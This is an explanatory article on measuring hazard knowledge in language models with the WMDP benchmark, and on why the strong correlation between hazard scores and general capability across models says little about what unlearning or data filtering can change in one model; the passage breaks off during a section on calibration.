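# Hazard knowledge in AI models: what the correlation across models shows and what can be changed within one model

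## What is hazard knowledge and how is it measured?

*Hazard knowledge* is whatever an AI model has learned that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large collections of text, some of which covers the biology of dangerous viruses, the chemistry of toxic compounds and methods of breaking into computers. Much hazard knowledge is ordinary specialist knowledge. Vaccine researchers may need to know how to rebuild a virus from its genetic sequence, and people who defend networks need to know how intruders hide their activity. Specialists call such knowledge dual-use, and because of it the category has no exact boundary.

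Developers test a model for hazard knowledge before release so that they can decide how strong its safeguards should be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) raises the concern that a general-purpose model can gather scattered information, explain it to a novice and help when a laboratory procedure goes wrong. It cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. In a US government competition on software security, one AI system found 77% of the weaknesses the organisers had planted. Several developers added safeguards to their 2025 models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4, although its tests had not definitively shown that the model had reached the company's danger threshold.

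The most direct way to find out whether a model helps a would-be attacker is an uplift study. Researchers give some people a task with access to the model, give others the same task with only the internet, and compare the results. Bengio and colleagues explain that such studies are rare in this field because they are expensive, running or publishing one risks breaching security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, and the findings may be useful to an attacker. An exam on the underlying knowledge measures less, but researchers can run it automatically on any model and rerun it on the same model after changing something.

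### The WMDP benchmark

The best-known public exam of this kind is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark, or fixed test for comparing models. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, built it because existing evaluations were private to the laboratories that ran them and covered only a few routes to misuse. They wanted a test that anyone could use to measure hazard knowledge and to compare methods of removing it. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a total cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

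Each question has four possible answers, one of them correct, so random guessing scores 25% on average. In the usual procedure, a program gives the model the question and the options, then checks which of the letters A to D the model assigns the highest probability of coming next. The model writes no text, so it cannot refuse, as it might if a user asked the same question in conversation. The percentage of correct answers is the model's *hazard score*. Li and colleagues divide the questions into three subsets and give the scores of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as an upper reference point.

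| Subset | Questions | What the questions cover | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1,273 | Dual-use virology, work that makes pathogens more dangerous, viral vectors, past bioweapons, ways of obtaining pathogens | 82.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | Background knowledge, scouting a target, finding weaknesses in code and network traffic, exploiting them, keeping control afterwards | 55.3% |
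| Chemistry | 408 | Properties of hazardous compounds, synthesis, procurement, purification, deployment, evading detection | 64.7% |

More than half of the questions are about cybersecurity, so an average over the whole benchmark is mostly a cybersecurity score, and careful users report the subsets separately. Roughly three-fifths of the cybersecurity questions concern finding weaknesses and preparing to exploit them, and many of those require the model to read code or a record of network traffic and reason about it. The biology questions depend more on recall than on this kind of reasoning.

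Developers use the benchmark in their own safety testing. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that the model scored 84% on biology and 66% on chemistry. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports scores of 78% to 86% on biology and 65% to 77% on chemistry for a coding model called CWM and three other openly available models.

WMDP has two published sizes. The first release had 4,157 questions, the figure given in the Center for AI Safety's launch announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*. The revised paper and the version in the 2024 conference proceedings, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*, give 3,668, and the subset sizes in the Amazon and CWM evaluations match the revised set. Li and colleagues also simplified CUT, the removal method in the first release, and renamed it RMU. Scores on the two sets are not strictly comparable, and a few results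 in the revised paper, including one experiment on retraining a model after removal, still come from the first release.

### Why the questions stop short of secrets

The answer key to an exam that asked directly how to make a weapon would contain instructions for making one. Li and colleagues therefore sort knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest level is general knowledge that a model should keep, such as what mitochondria do or what ransomware is. The highest is material that would directly enable an attack, such as a recipe for a pathogen or the means to disable a power grid. WMDP tests only the middle level, which includes expert-level virology, reconstructing viruses from genetic sequences, and reverse-engineering software.

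To choose questions, the question writers first worked out how an attack would proceed, from idea to execution, and what an attacker would need to know. They then looked for facts related to the dangerous material in one of three ways. Some facts are precursors. For example, a person who wants to design a new virus would first have to understand published research on making existing ones more transmissible. Others are neighbours of the dangerous material. These matter most in chemistry, where harmless and sensitive questions about synthesis or procurement are closely related, and the writers picked questions near the boundary. The rest are components. A cyberweapon needs a way to spread, a trigger and a harmful payload, and separate questions can cover each of these without any question describing the whole weapon. The writers preferred components whose use is mainly offensive, because removing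 defensive knowledge from a model would make it less useful to defenders.

The team then dropped any question that domain experts flagged as too sensitive. Biology and chemistry raised most of the concern, so two more experts judged every question in those subsets. Lawyers also checked the benchmark against US export controls.

All this assumes that a model with more knowledge at the middle level also has more at the top level. That is easy to believe of a model nobody has tampered with, because both kinds of knowledge come from the same journals and websites. It is less obvious for a model from which someone has tried to remove hazard knowledge. A crude method might remove the facts on the exam but leave more dangerous ones, in which case a lower score would be falsely reassuring.

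During construction, the team had removed 122 biology questions that experts flagged as too sensitive to publish, and kept them as a private set. To test this, Li and colleagues tried both the public and private questions on Zephyr-7B, a small open model with about seven billion parameters. The model's accuracy was similar on the two sets, both before and after they applied RMU. RMU had therefore removed knowledge beyond what the published questions covered, and it did so without training on the questions in either set, since it used a collection of scientific papers.

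This evidence is useful but limited to one model, one method and one of the three subjects. With 122 questions, chance alone can move a score by about eight percentage points in either direction, so the test could have missed a modest gap between the two exams, though it would have caught a large one. Li and colleagues also write, in introducing the benchmark, that they have shown that lower-scoring models are less capable of malicious use. The experiment doesn't show this, because it compared one set of multiple-choice questions with another and included no attempts at misuse.

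### What a high or a low score means

Li and colleagues conclude that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help an attacker, but that a model with a high score may still be harmless, because making a weapon takes more than the right facts. Someone also has to put those facts in order, carry out the steps and recover when a step fails.

Developers give the same warning about their own results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats its scores on the 408 chemistry questions as a measure of knowledge. The scores do not show whether the model would give hazardous help in conversation or could use what it knows in a task with many steps. Li and colleagues suggest that a high score could trigger fuller testing, for example by biosecurity experts who try to extract dangerous help from the model.

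The inference from a low score also holds only if the wrong answers come from missing knowledge. A model can fail a question even when the answer is still stored in it. Researchers can check for this, and any claim to have removed hazard knowledge depends on such checks. If the knowledge is in fact missing, WMDP is better suited to judging whether a removal worked than whether a model is dangerous.

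### Comparing a model with itself

A hazard score means little without a measure of what else the model can do, because a model with no knowledge at all also has no hazard knowledge. Researchers therefore report a general benchmark alongside WMDP, most often MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). They designed it to measure what a model has learned from its training text. It has 15,908 four-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine, drawn largely from practice papers for real examinations. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, scored 43.9%, and smaller versions scored close to 25%. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 90%. MMLU is still a standard benchmark, and *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task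 Learning* (2026) analyses the answers of 4,272 models to it. Its subjects include virology and computer security, which border on hazard knowledge, so researchers can also use it to check whether removing hazard knowledge has damaged related knowledge.

*Pretraining* is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns patterns from a very large body of text. *Fine-tuning* is further training on additional data, to adapt the model to a task or change how it behaves. *Unlearning* is further training that tries to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model. *Data filtering* removes chosen text from the training material before training, so that the model never learns from it. A *paired baseline* is an otherwise identical model that did not undergo the unlearning or filtering, and comparing the two models' scores gives evidence of the intervention's effect. For unlearning,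 the baseline needs no extra training because it is the same model before unlearning. For data filtering, researchers have to train a second model on the unfiltered text, which is a large part of why such experiments are scarcer.

Raw scores are awkward to compare with a baseline, because the scale effectively starts at 25 and not at zero. A model that drops from 60% to 30% has not kept half of its knowledge. It is useful to subtract the guessing rate first:

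share retained = (score after − 25) / (score before − 25)

"Before" stands for the paired baseline's score. If a model knows the answer to some fraction *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, its expected score is 100*k* + 25(1 − *k*), or 25 + 75*k*. Subtracting 25 leaves 75*k*. Dividing one such figure by another cancels the 75 and leaves the ratio of what the model knows now to what it knew before.

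In Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered the biology score from 63.7% to 31.2% and the cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 28.2%. The biology score fell by about twice as many points because the model had much less cybersecurity knowledge to lose, but the shares retained were nearly the same, at 16% for biology and 17% for cybersecurity. The model's MMLU score fell from 58.1% to 57.1%, a share retained of 97%.

The measure treats every answer as either known or guessed, but models often have partial knowledge that lets them rule out two of the options. A score slightly below 25% gives a negative share retained, which is best read as zero. The share is also unreliable when the baseline score is not far above chance. Zephyr-7B started at 45.8% on chemistry, about 21 points above chance. With only 408 questions, the sampling error near chance is about four points either way, which makes the share retained uncertain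 by about 20 percentage points. The measure therefore could not detect a small change in a weak model's chemistry knowledge.

The share retained always compares one model with its own baseline. Most of what people know about hazard scores comes instead from comparing many models from different makers, where the more capable models nearly always have higher hazard scores. These models differ in size, training text and much else, and usually nobody has tried to remove hazard knowledge from any of them. What can we infer from a trend across models about how much hazard knowledge one particular model must have?

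## How closely does hazard knowledge follow general capability across models?

The finding that hazard knowledge rises with general capability comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which examined whether dozens of AI safety benchmarks, including WMDP, measure anything separate from general ability. If more capable models automatically do better on a "safety" benchmark, a developer can pass off ordinary progress as progress on safety, a practice called safetywashing.

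### One number for general ability

Ren and colleagues first needed a single capability score for each model. They tested 26 chat models, which developers have fine-tuned for conversation, and 27 base models, which have had only pretraining, and analysed the two groups separately. They ran every model on twelve ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU, medical exam questions, school science questions, two mathematics tests and several common-sense tests.

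The results form a matrix with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The columns are awkward to combine, because a ten-point lead means much more on a benchmark where all models score between 70% and 82% than on one where they range from 20% to 90%. The authors therefore standardised each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weights, one per benchmark, that make the weighted sum of a model's results vary as much as possible from model to model. That weighted sum is the model's *capability score*:

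capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each *z* is the model's standardised result on one benchmark, and each *w* is that benchmark's weight. The squared weights must add up to one, because otherwise larger weights alone would increase the variation. In practice, a benchmark gets a large weight if its results correlate with those on the other benchmarks.

A score of zero is the average for the group. Among the chat models, scores run from −7.56 for Alibaba's very small Qwen-1.5 0.5B to 4.85 for Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B. The score accounts for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' benchmark results and 78.3% in the base models'. With 26 models and twelve unrelated benchmarks, the figure would be roughly 20% by chance, so the benchmarks clearly have a lot in common. When a reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a forum post about the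 study, asked why the benchmarks had not simply been averaged, co-author adamk replied that an average would probably give very similar results.

Among base models, capability in this sense had a 96.5% correlation with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Where no compute figure had been published, the authors estimated it as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The number of parameters is a poorer guide to capability. Llama-3 8B Instruct has a capability score of 1.10, while Qwen-1.5 72B Chat, with nine times as many parameters, has a score of 0.76.

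### The WMDP correlations

For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability score and by benchmark score and calculated how well the two orders agree. The measure they used is Spearman's rank correlation. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, then, when there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)

Two identical rankings have a correlation of 1, exactly opposite rankings have −1, and unrelated rankings have about 0. The authors write these values as percentages, so −87.5% means −0.875.

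| WMDP subset | Capability score, chat models | Training compute, chat models | Capability score, base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | −87.5% | −91.1% | −92.5% |
| Chemistry | −81.1% | −83.0% | −90.8% |
| Cybersecurity | −86.0% | −85.7% | −88.4% |

The correlations are negative because the authors scored every benchmark so that a higher number meant a safer model, which for WMDP meant inverting the accuracy. WMDP accuracy itself therefore rises with capability, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.88 in chat models. The figures for compute cover only the 21 chat models whose compute the authors knew or could estimate, which may explain the small differences between the first two columns.

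WMDP biosecurity's 87.5% correlation with the capability composite is higher than the 81.5% correlation between scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. It is also well above the average correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks, which is 67.5% among the chat models. The authors treat anything below 40% as low. The comparison with pairs of benchmarks somewhat overstates how high WMDP's correlation is, because a composite of twelve tests is less noisy than any one test and so tends to correlate better with everything. A fairer comparison is with each capability benchmark's correlation with the composite, which ranges from 61.5% for the harder mathematics test to 89.7% for the medical questions, with MMLU at 83.2%. Only four of the twelve exceed WMDP biosecurity's figure, even though all twelve helped to determine the composite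 and WMDP did not. WMDP therefore seems to rank ordinary models much as a capability benchmark would.

Ren and colleagues nevertheless conclude that benchmarks of this kind are generally not prone to safetywashing, because the correlation between capability and safety score is negative. A developer who trains a more capable model can expect its safety score on WMDP to get worse, so the developer cannot present the extra capability as a safety gain. Improving the score without giving up capability requires suppressing the hazard knowledge specifically. However, a developer could still get a flattering score by releasing a weak model.

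### General knowledge, mathematics and willingness to help

The version of the study published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has somewhat different figures. For that version, Ren and colleagues used 22 chat models and 24 base models, added two benchmarks to the capability score, and computed the score from rank correlations to reduce the influence of extreme results. The score accounts for 71% of the variation in chat models and 72% in base models. The WMDP correlations for chat models are −0.87 for biosecurity, −0.86 for chemistry and −0.87 for cybersecurity. The chemistry figure changed most, from −0.81, and is now close to the other two. The base-model figures range from −0.86 to −0.91. The result evidently does not depend on the details of the calculation, although the two versions share most of their models.

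This version also splits general capability into three parts and gives the correlation of WMDP with each. The table shows these correlations with the sign reversed, so a positive number means hazard knowledge rises with that part of capability.

| WMDP subset | General knowledge | Common sense | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Chemistry | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
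| Cybersecurity | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

The knowledge score combines MMLU, the medical exam questions and the school science questions. WMDP ranks models in almost the same order as these three tests, and in a noticeably different order from the mathematics tests. This fits its design as an exam on specialist facts. Scores on the cybersecurity questions follow general knowledge at least as closely as scores on the biology questions do, which is more surprising because the cybersecurity questions involve a lot of reasoning about code.

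Some of this agreement could come from the test format. WMDP and all three knowledge tests are multiple-choice, whereas the mathematics tests require models to produce their own answers. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of benchmarks and found that a shared format predicted high correlation between benchmarks better than a shared subject did. But most of that effect came from tests in which another AI model grades free-form answers, and multiple-choice tests did not separate cleanly from tests with short exact answers. The common-sense tests are also mostly multiple-choice, yet WMDP correlates with them much less than with the knowledge tests, so format is unlikely to be the main explanation.

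The close link to capability is specific to tests of what a model knows. Ren and colleagues also ran HarmBench, in which models receive harmful requests and are scored on whether they comply. For plain requests for biological and chemical help, the correlation between capability and safe behaviour was −58.0% in base models and only −9.3% in chat models. More capable base models were more likely to assist, but this tendency almost disappeared among chat models, which developers usually train to refuse such requests. Fine-tuning for conversation had much less effect on the correlation for WMDP biosecurity, which tests hazard knowledge: it was −92.5% in base models and −87.5% in chat models.

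Correlations with capability vary more across cybersecurity tests. On CyberSecEval 2, a suite from Meta, the correlations for chat models range from −85.8% on a test of whether models suggest insecure code to +40.4% on a test of whether they refuse to assist with cyberattacks. The correlation is −50.3% on a test of exploiting software weaknesses. The 0.86 correlation between cyber risk and capability therefore applies to WMDP's questions, and a different test could give a much weaker correlation.

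### What a rank correlation leaves out

Spearman's measure uses only the order of the models. Suppose three models, from least to most capable, have hazard scores of 30%, 31% and 32%, and three others, in the same order, have scores of 30%, 55% and 80%. Both groups have a perfect correlation of 1, although hazard scores rise by only 2 percentage points in the first group and by 50 in the second.

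This point came up in the forum discussion of the study. A diagram in the paper describes benchmarks with both a high correlation and a high slope as open to safetywashing, and a commenter called nostalgebraist asked what "slope" meant, as the methods section never defines it. If it is the slope of a fitted straight line, the commenter noted, it is closely tied to the correlation:

slope = correlation × (spread of benchmark scores / spread of capability scores)

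Given the correlation, the slope adds only information about how widely the scores vary, so reporting that variation directly, or reporting the slope alone, would be clearer. In reply, adamk largely agreed and explained that the team had focused on correlations to have one standard measure for all benchmarks.

The formula applies to the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which uses the scores themselves. It does not work with a rank correlation, because ranking discards the distances between scores. In that case, the models' individual scores are needed to work out how large an increase in hazard score accompanies a given gain in capability.

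A high rank correlation can also hide individual exceptions. With 26 models, a correlation of 0.875 means that a model's places in the hazard and capability rankings typically differ by about four, though a few models could differ by much more. If the two rankings agreed perfectly and someone then removed all hazard knowledge from the most capable model, that model would drop to the bottom of the hazard ranking and the correlation would fall from 1 to 0.78. Doing the same to a model in the middle of the ranking would lower the correlation only to 0.95. A set of models can therefore show a correlation as high as the one Ren and colleagues found even if one of them departs from the trend completely.

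The models studied probably included none that had undergone unlearning or data filtering aimed at hazard knowledge. The appendix lists ordinary public releases from 2023 and 2024 and doesn't identify any as having been treated this way. The correlation therefore describes models built in the usual way. The main analysis also excludes closed models such as GPT-4o, for technical reasons, so it doesn't cover the strongest systems of the time.

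### How many independent models?

If the 26 chat models were independent observations, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.875 would run from about 0.70 to 0.95. With an interval that wide, the difference between biosecurity and chemistry in the first table is too small to mean much.

The models are not independent, however. They come from eight developers, and eight of the 26 belong to one family, Alibaba's Qwen-1.5. Models in a family usually share an architecture and much of their training text and differ mainly in size. Within Qwen-1.5, capability scores rise with size in every step but one (the 72-billion-parameter model scores slightly below the 32-billion one). These eight models are good evidence that a larger Qwen knows more than a smaller one, but much weaker evidence about how much hazard knowledge depends on a developer's choice of training text. The base models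 are not an independent check either, since most of them are the same models before fine-tuning.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, show that correlations based on a few models can be misleading. They studied safety tests for agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools. Among their first seven models, two of the tests appeared to conflict, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between their scores. Among 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Even with the full set of 18, leaving out one developer's models gave correlations from −0.22 to +0.39, depending on the developer.

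The WMDP result is better supported because it rests on more models and a much stronger relation, and it appears in all three subjects. But a wide range of ability makes a high correlation easier to obtain. The chat models run from half a billion parameters to well over a hundred billion, and the smallest would be expected to know less virology than the largest. Among models of similar ability, such as the leading systems of a given year, the ranking on hazard knowledge could be much less predictable.

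### Newer models

The models in the study are now old. Desai and colleagues come close to repeating the analysis on a newer and more varied set of 53 chat-type models from 31 families, with the open models ranging from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. They placed WMDP in a group of three benchmarks labelled "unsafe behavior". When scored so that higher means safer, the group has a strong negative correlation with capability benchmarks, the same direction as in 2024. They resampled whole model families to calculate confidence intervals, which directly addresses the problem of related models. Their main findings also held when they analysed models released before and after October 2024 separately.

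Desai and colleagues also analysed answers to individual questions. For pairs of benchmarks, they fitted statistical models that predict which questions each AI model will answer correctly. One version gave each AI model a single ability for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate ability for each. When one benchmark tested unsafe behaviour and the other tested capability, separate abilities improved the predictions by only 0.016, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For two capability benchmarks, the improvement was 0.012. A single general ability thus explains answers to the unsafe-behaviour benchmarks nearly as well as it explains answers to the capability benchmarks.

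This supports the older result, with two qualifications. The group's average doesn't measure hazard knowledge alone, because the other benchmarks test sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user) and attitudes related to risks from advanced AI. The models also had to write out their answers, so a refusal would presumably have counted as wrong.

Newer measures of general capability agree closely with each other. The scale in *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) correlates at 0.93 with the capability index of the research group Epoch AI across 504 models, and at 0.88 with release date across 757. The choice of capability score is therefore unlikely to matter much in a repeat of the 2024 analysis.

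The *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 leading systems by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The institute's post introducing the results, *Read the Frontier AI Trends Report*, describes a private set of biology questions on which people with a doctorate in the subject score 40–50% on average. A model first beat them in 2024, and later models have far surpassed them. In cybersecurity, the institute found that models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and about half by 2025. These tests are private, so developers are less likely to have trained on the questions, and the cybersecurity tests require a model to carry out a task. The results show that hazard-related ability has grown along with general ability, but not how closely the two are related from one model to the next, because the published trends follow the leading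 systems over time and do not compare each system's result with a capability score.

WMDP may become less useful for measuring how closely hazard knowledge follows general capability. The biosecurity scores of GPT-4 and the newer models in the Amazon and CWM evaluations all lie within about eight points of one another. When scores bunch near the top of a scale, chance differences of a point or two reorder the models, and the rank correlation falls even if the underlying relation is unchanged. Desai and colleagues checked for this and found that WMDP still separated the best models from the middling ones in their set, but that set included many small models. A future drop in the correlation among leading models could therefore come from bunched scores rather than a weaker relation.

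The correlation could also drop if developers start to reduce hazard knowledge in their models. In the forum discussion, the commenter shash42 argued that the correlations mostly reflect how AI has developed so far, and that more capable models might look safer on WMDP if future releases used unlearning. Adamk accepted that the correlations are not causal and said the authors do not claim they will persist in models with new safety techniques. In the conference version of the study, Ren and colleagues similarly write that such risks tend to worsen with scale "unless mitigated by specific interventions".

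## Why does the correlation not show what can be changed in one model?

Someone who knows only a model's capability score can use the trend across models to guess its hazard score. A developer deciding whether to filter the training text or apply unlearning needs to know how much doing so would change their model's hazard score. A high correlation among models that have had neither treatment is good evidence for the guess, but it provides almost no information about the effect of either one.

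### Both questions in one equation

A single equation can hold both questions:

H = a + bC + gT + d(T × C) + e

*H* is a model's hazard score and *C* is its capability score. *T* is 1 if the developer took a measure aimed at hazard knowledge and 0 otherwise. The other letters stand for:

- *a*, the expected hazard score of an untreated model with a capability score of zero
- *b*, the average rise in hazard score for each extra unit of capability among untreated models
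- *g*, the effect of the measure on a model with a capability score of zero
- *d*, the amount by which that effect changes with each extra unit of capability
- *e*, everything else that puts a model above or below its expected score

The straight line is a simplification, because a hazard score has a floor near 25% and a ceiling at 100%. Each kind of measure would also need its own *g* and *d*.

For an untreated model, *T* is zero and the equation is H = a + bC + e. For a treated model, it is H = (a + g) + (b + d)C + e. The measure therefore changes the expected hazard score at capability C by g + dC.

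As far as the models' documentation shows, every model that Ren and colleagues tested had *T* = 0. Such data can give a good estimate of *b* but no estimate of *g* or *d*, because both are multiplied by zero for every model, so any values fit equally well.

Suppose *a* is 50 and *b* is 4. Untreated models with capability scores of 0, 2 and 4 then have expected hazard scores of 50%, 58% and 66%. The table shows what treated models would score under four invented pairs of values for *g* and *d*.

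| What the measure does | g | d | C = 0 | C = 2 | C = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 50% | 58% | 66% |
| Reduces all models equally | −24 | 0 | 26% | 34% | 42% |
| Works better on capable models | −24 | −4 | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| Works worse on capable models | −24 | +5 | 26% | 44% | 62% |

A researcher who tests only untreated models finds 50%, 58% and 66% in all four cases, and testing thousands more would not distinguish the cases. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) defines a quantity as identifiable, under a given set of assumptions, if any two causal models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same observed data also give the same value for the quantity. The four cases produce the same data for untreated models but have different values of *g* and *d*, so neither is identifiable from those data. Estimating *g* requires testing at least one treated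 model, and estimating *d* requires testing treated models of different capability.

An intervention usually lowers general capability a little as well. If it moves a model's capability from C₀ to C₁, the expected hazard score changes by

H₁ − H₀ = b(C₁ − C₀) + g + dC₁

The first term is the fall the trend would predict from the lost capability alone, and the rest is specific to the measure. Comparing a model with its paired baseline also removes most of *e*, because the two share an architecture and nearly all of their training.

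Because *b* describes the average difference between models, it may not predict the effect of raising one model's capability, which a developer can do in many ways. Extra training on mathematics and extra training on biology papers might each add a unit to the capability score, but there is no reason to expect them to add the same amount to the hazard score.

### How much one treated model changes the correlation

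Even a high correlation can hide a model that has lost all its hazard knowledge, and the arithmetic is short. Take 26 models whose capability and hazard rankings agree perfectly, and suppose that a developer removes all hazard knowledge from the model that is *k*th from the bottom. It falls *k* − 1 places, to the bottom of the hazard ranking, and each of the *k* − 1 models that were below it moves up one place. The squared rank differences then add up to

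Σd² = (k − 1)² + (k − 1) = k(k − 1)

(Here *d* is the difference between ranks in the formula for Spearman's correlation, not the *d* in the equation above.) With 26 models, n(n² − 1) is 26 × 675 = 17,550, so the correlation is 1 − 6k(k − 1)/17,550.

| Treated model | Σd² | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 13th from the bottom | 12² + 12 = 156 | 0.95 |
| 20th from the bottom | 19² + 19 = 380 | 0.87 |
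| 26th from the bottom (the most capable) | 25² + 25 = 650 | 0.78 |

The result in the middle row almost exactly matches the figure Ren and colleagues found for biosecurity, though nothing suggests that the real figure arose this way. A single model affects the correlation less in larger sets. Treating the most capable of *n* models lowers a perfect correlation to 1 − 6/(n + 1), which is 0.89 for the 53 models Desai and colleagues tested.

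### Shared ingredients

Two properties can rise together because one produces the other, or because something else produces both. Francis Galton, who discovered correlation as a statistical measure in the 1880s, thought of it as the result of common causes. Pearl recounts in *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect* (2009) that Galton compared people's forearm length with their head size and explained the relation this way. On that explanation, an accident that shortened someone's forearm would not change the size of their head.

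For language models, the obvious common causes are training text and compute. A developer who can afford a larger training run usually trains a larger model on more text. The added text includes more law, history and mathematics, as well as more virology papers and discussion of software weaknesses. A larger model can also retain more rare facts from the same text. Capability and hazard scores would therefore rise together across models even if the virology papers contributed almost nothing to a model's knowledge of law or skill at mathematics.

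If a developer leaves the virology papers out of the training data and keeps everything else, general capability should stay nearly the same, while the hazard score should lose whatever those papers contributed. The score may fall only partway, since textbooks on genetics and immunology cover some of the same facts. The correlation can't show how far it would fall, because none of the models behind it was trained on plenty of ordinary text and no hazardous text.

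Pearl gives a formula for the simplest version of this problem, in which all relations are linear and both variables are on a scale with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one:

observed correlation = direct effect + covariance of the unmeasured causes

An observed correlation of 0.9 could come entirely from a direct effect, entirely from covariance due to shared causes, or from any mixture of the two that adds up to 0.9. We can't tell which from the observations alone.

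The slightly closer link between WMDP biology scores and training compute fits a common cause, but the difference is too small to be much evidence. Compute might instead raise capability, which then raises hazard knowledge.

### The same mistake in other fields

In 1950 the sociologist Robinson described the same problem in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, criticising colleagues who used statistics about areas to draw conclusions about people. Using the 1930 US census, he compared the percentage of residents born abroad with the percentage who were illiterate. Across nine regions the correlation was −0.62, so regions with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. Among individuals the correlation was +0.12. About 10% of immigrants were illiterate, compared with 3% of people born in the US.

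Regional percentages show how many residents are immigrants and how many are illiterate, but not how many are both, so many different individual correlations fit the same regional figures. The regional and individual correlations can differ greatly in size even when they have the same sign. For race and illiteracy, Robinson found a correlation of 0.95 across regions and 0.20 among individuals.

An AI model is not a group of smaller models, so the analogy is loose. Psychology offers a closer one, because psychologists distinguish comparing people from following one person. *Individuals are not small groups, II* (2019), a blog post by a clinical psychologist, points out that much of the evidence for a strong link between anxiety and depression comes from comparing different people. More comparisons of that kind cannot show whether the two rise and fall together in a particular person. For example,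 fast typists are often practised and make few errors, yet most people make more errors when they try to type faster than usual.

In economics, the mistake concerned policy. Forecasting models in the 1970s implied that a government could permanently reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, published in 1976, showed how such a relation could forecast well and still be useless for choosing a policy. In one of his examples, businesses see the price of their own product but can't tell at once whether a rise reflects demand for it or inflation in general. They produce more when prices rise faster than they expected:

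output = normal output + k × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

While average inflation is steady, expected inflation is constant, and output rises reliably with inflation in the data. If the government permanently raises average inflation and everyone knows it, expected inflation rises by the same amount and the extra output disappears.

Lucas's warning about changed conditions applies here, although his mechanism does not, because nothing like a business's expectations connects training text to a WMDP score. The trend across models holds for the *default recipe*, meaning the usual way of building models in a given period, without measures aimed at hazard knowledge. It may not hold for a model whose developer departs from that recipe. Ren and colleagues seem to accept this, since they recommend regularly rechecking how safety benchmarks relate to capability as developers adopt new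 training techniques.

Pearl describes the general distinction as one between seeing and doing. If we see that the grass is wet, it probably rained. If we make the grass wet with a hose, the chance that it rained stays where it was. Ordinary probability notation has no way to express the second case, so he adds an operator called *do*. In that notation, the trend across models and the average effect of a measure are different quantities:

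- trend across models: E(H | C = c), the average hazard score of models that we see have capability *c*
- effect of a measure: E(H | do(T = 1)) − E(H | do(T = 0)), the average change if developers apply it

Pearl's example of the dispute over smoking shows that a possible common cause does not rule out a causal link. In 1964 the US Surgeon General linked smoking to lung cancer on the basis of observational studies. The tobacco industry and some prominent statisticians, including Ronald Fisher, attacked such studies, arguing that an unknown gene might cause both lung cancer and a craving for nicotine. Pearl notes that data on smoking and cancer alone could fit either explanation perfectly. The critics' logic was right, but smoking does cause lung cancer. Similarly, the possibility of a common cause does not show that developers can separate hazard knowledge from general ability, only that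 the correlation leaves the question open.

Researchers could not order people to smoke, so they combined observations with assumptions about how smoking might cause cancer. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) explain in *Causal Inference* that predicting the results of interventions takes more assumptions than describing associations. AI developers are in a much better position because they can apply unlearning to a copy of a model, or train two models on different text, and measure the difference.

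More elaborate statistics on existing scores cannot replace such an experiment. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a thesis that infers underlying abilities from a public leaderboard, sometimes describes those abilities as causing benchmark scores. But it also cautions that its statistical model is purely observational, which limits any causal reading.

### A parallel from the same study

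Ren and colleagues found a similar split between comparisons across models and comparisons within one in their work on calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model is 70% confident in its answers, 70% of them are correct. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities a model gives and the correct answers. Lower is better. Ren and colleagues split it into two parts:

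Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

Here *c* is the model's confidence and *p* is the share of correct answers among those given with that confidence. The first part measures calibration error. The second, called refinement, is small when a model is highly accurate.

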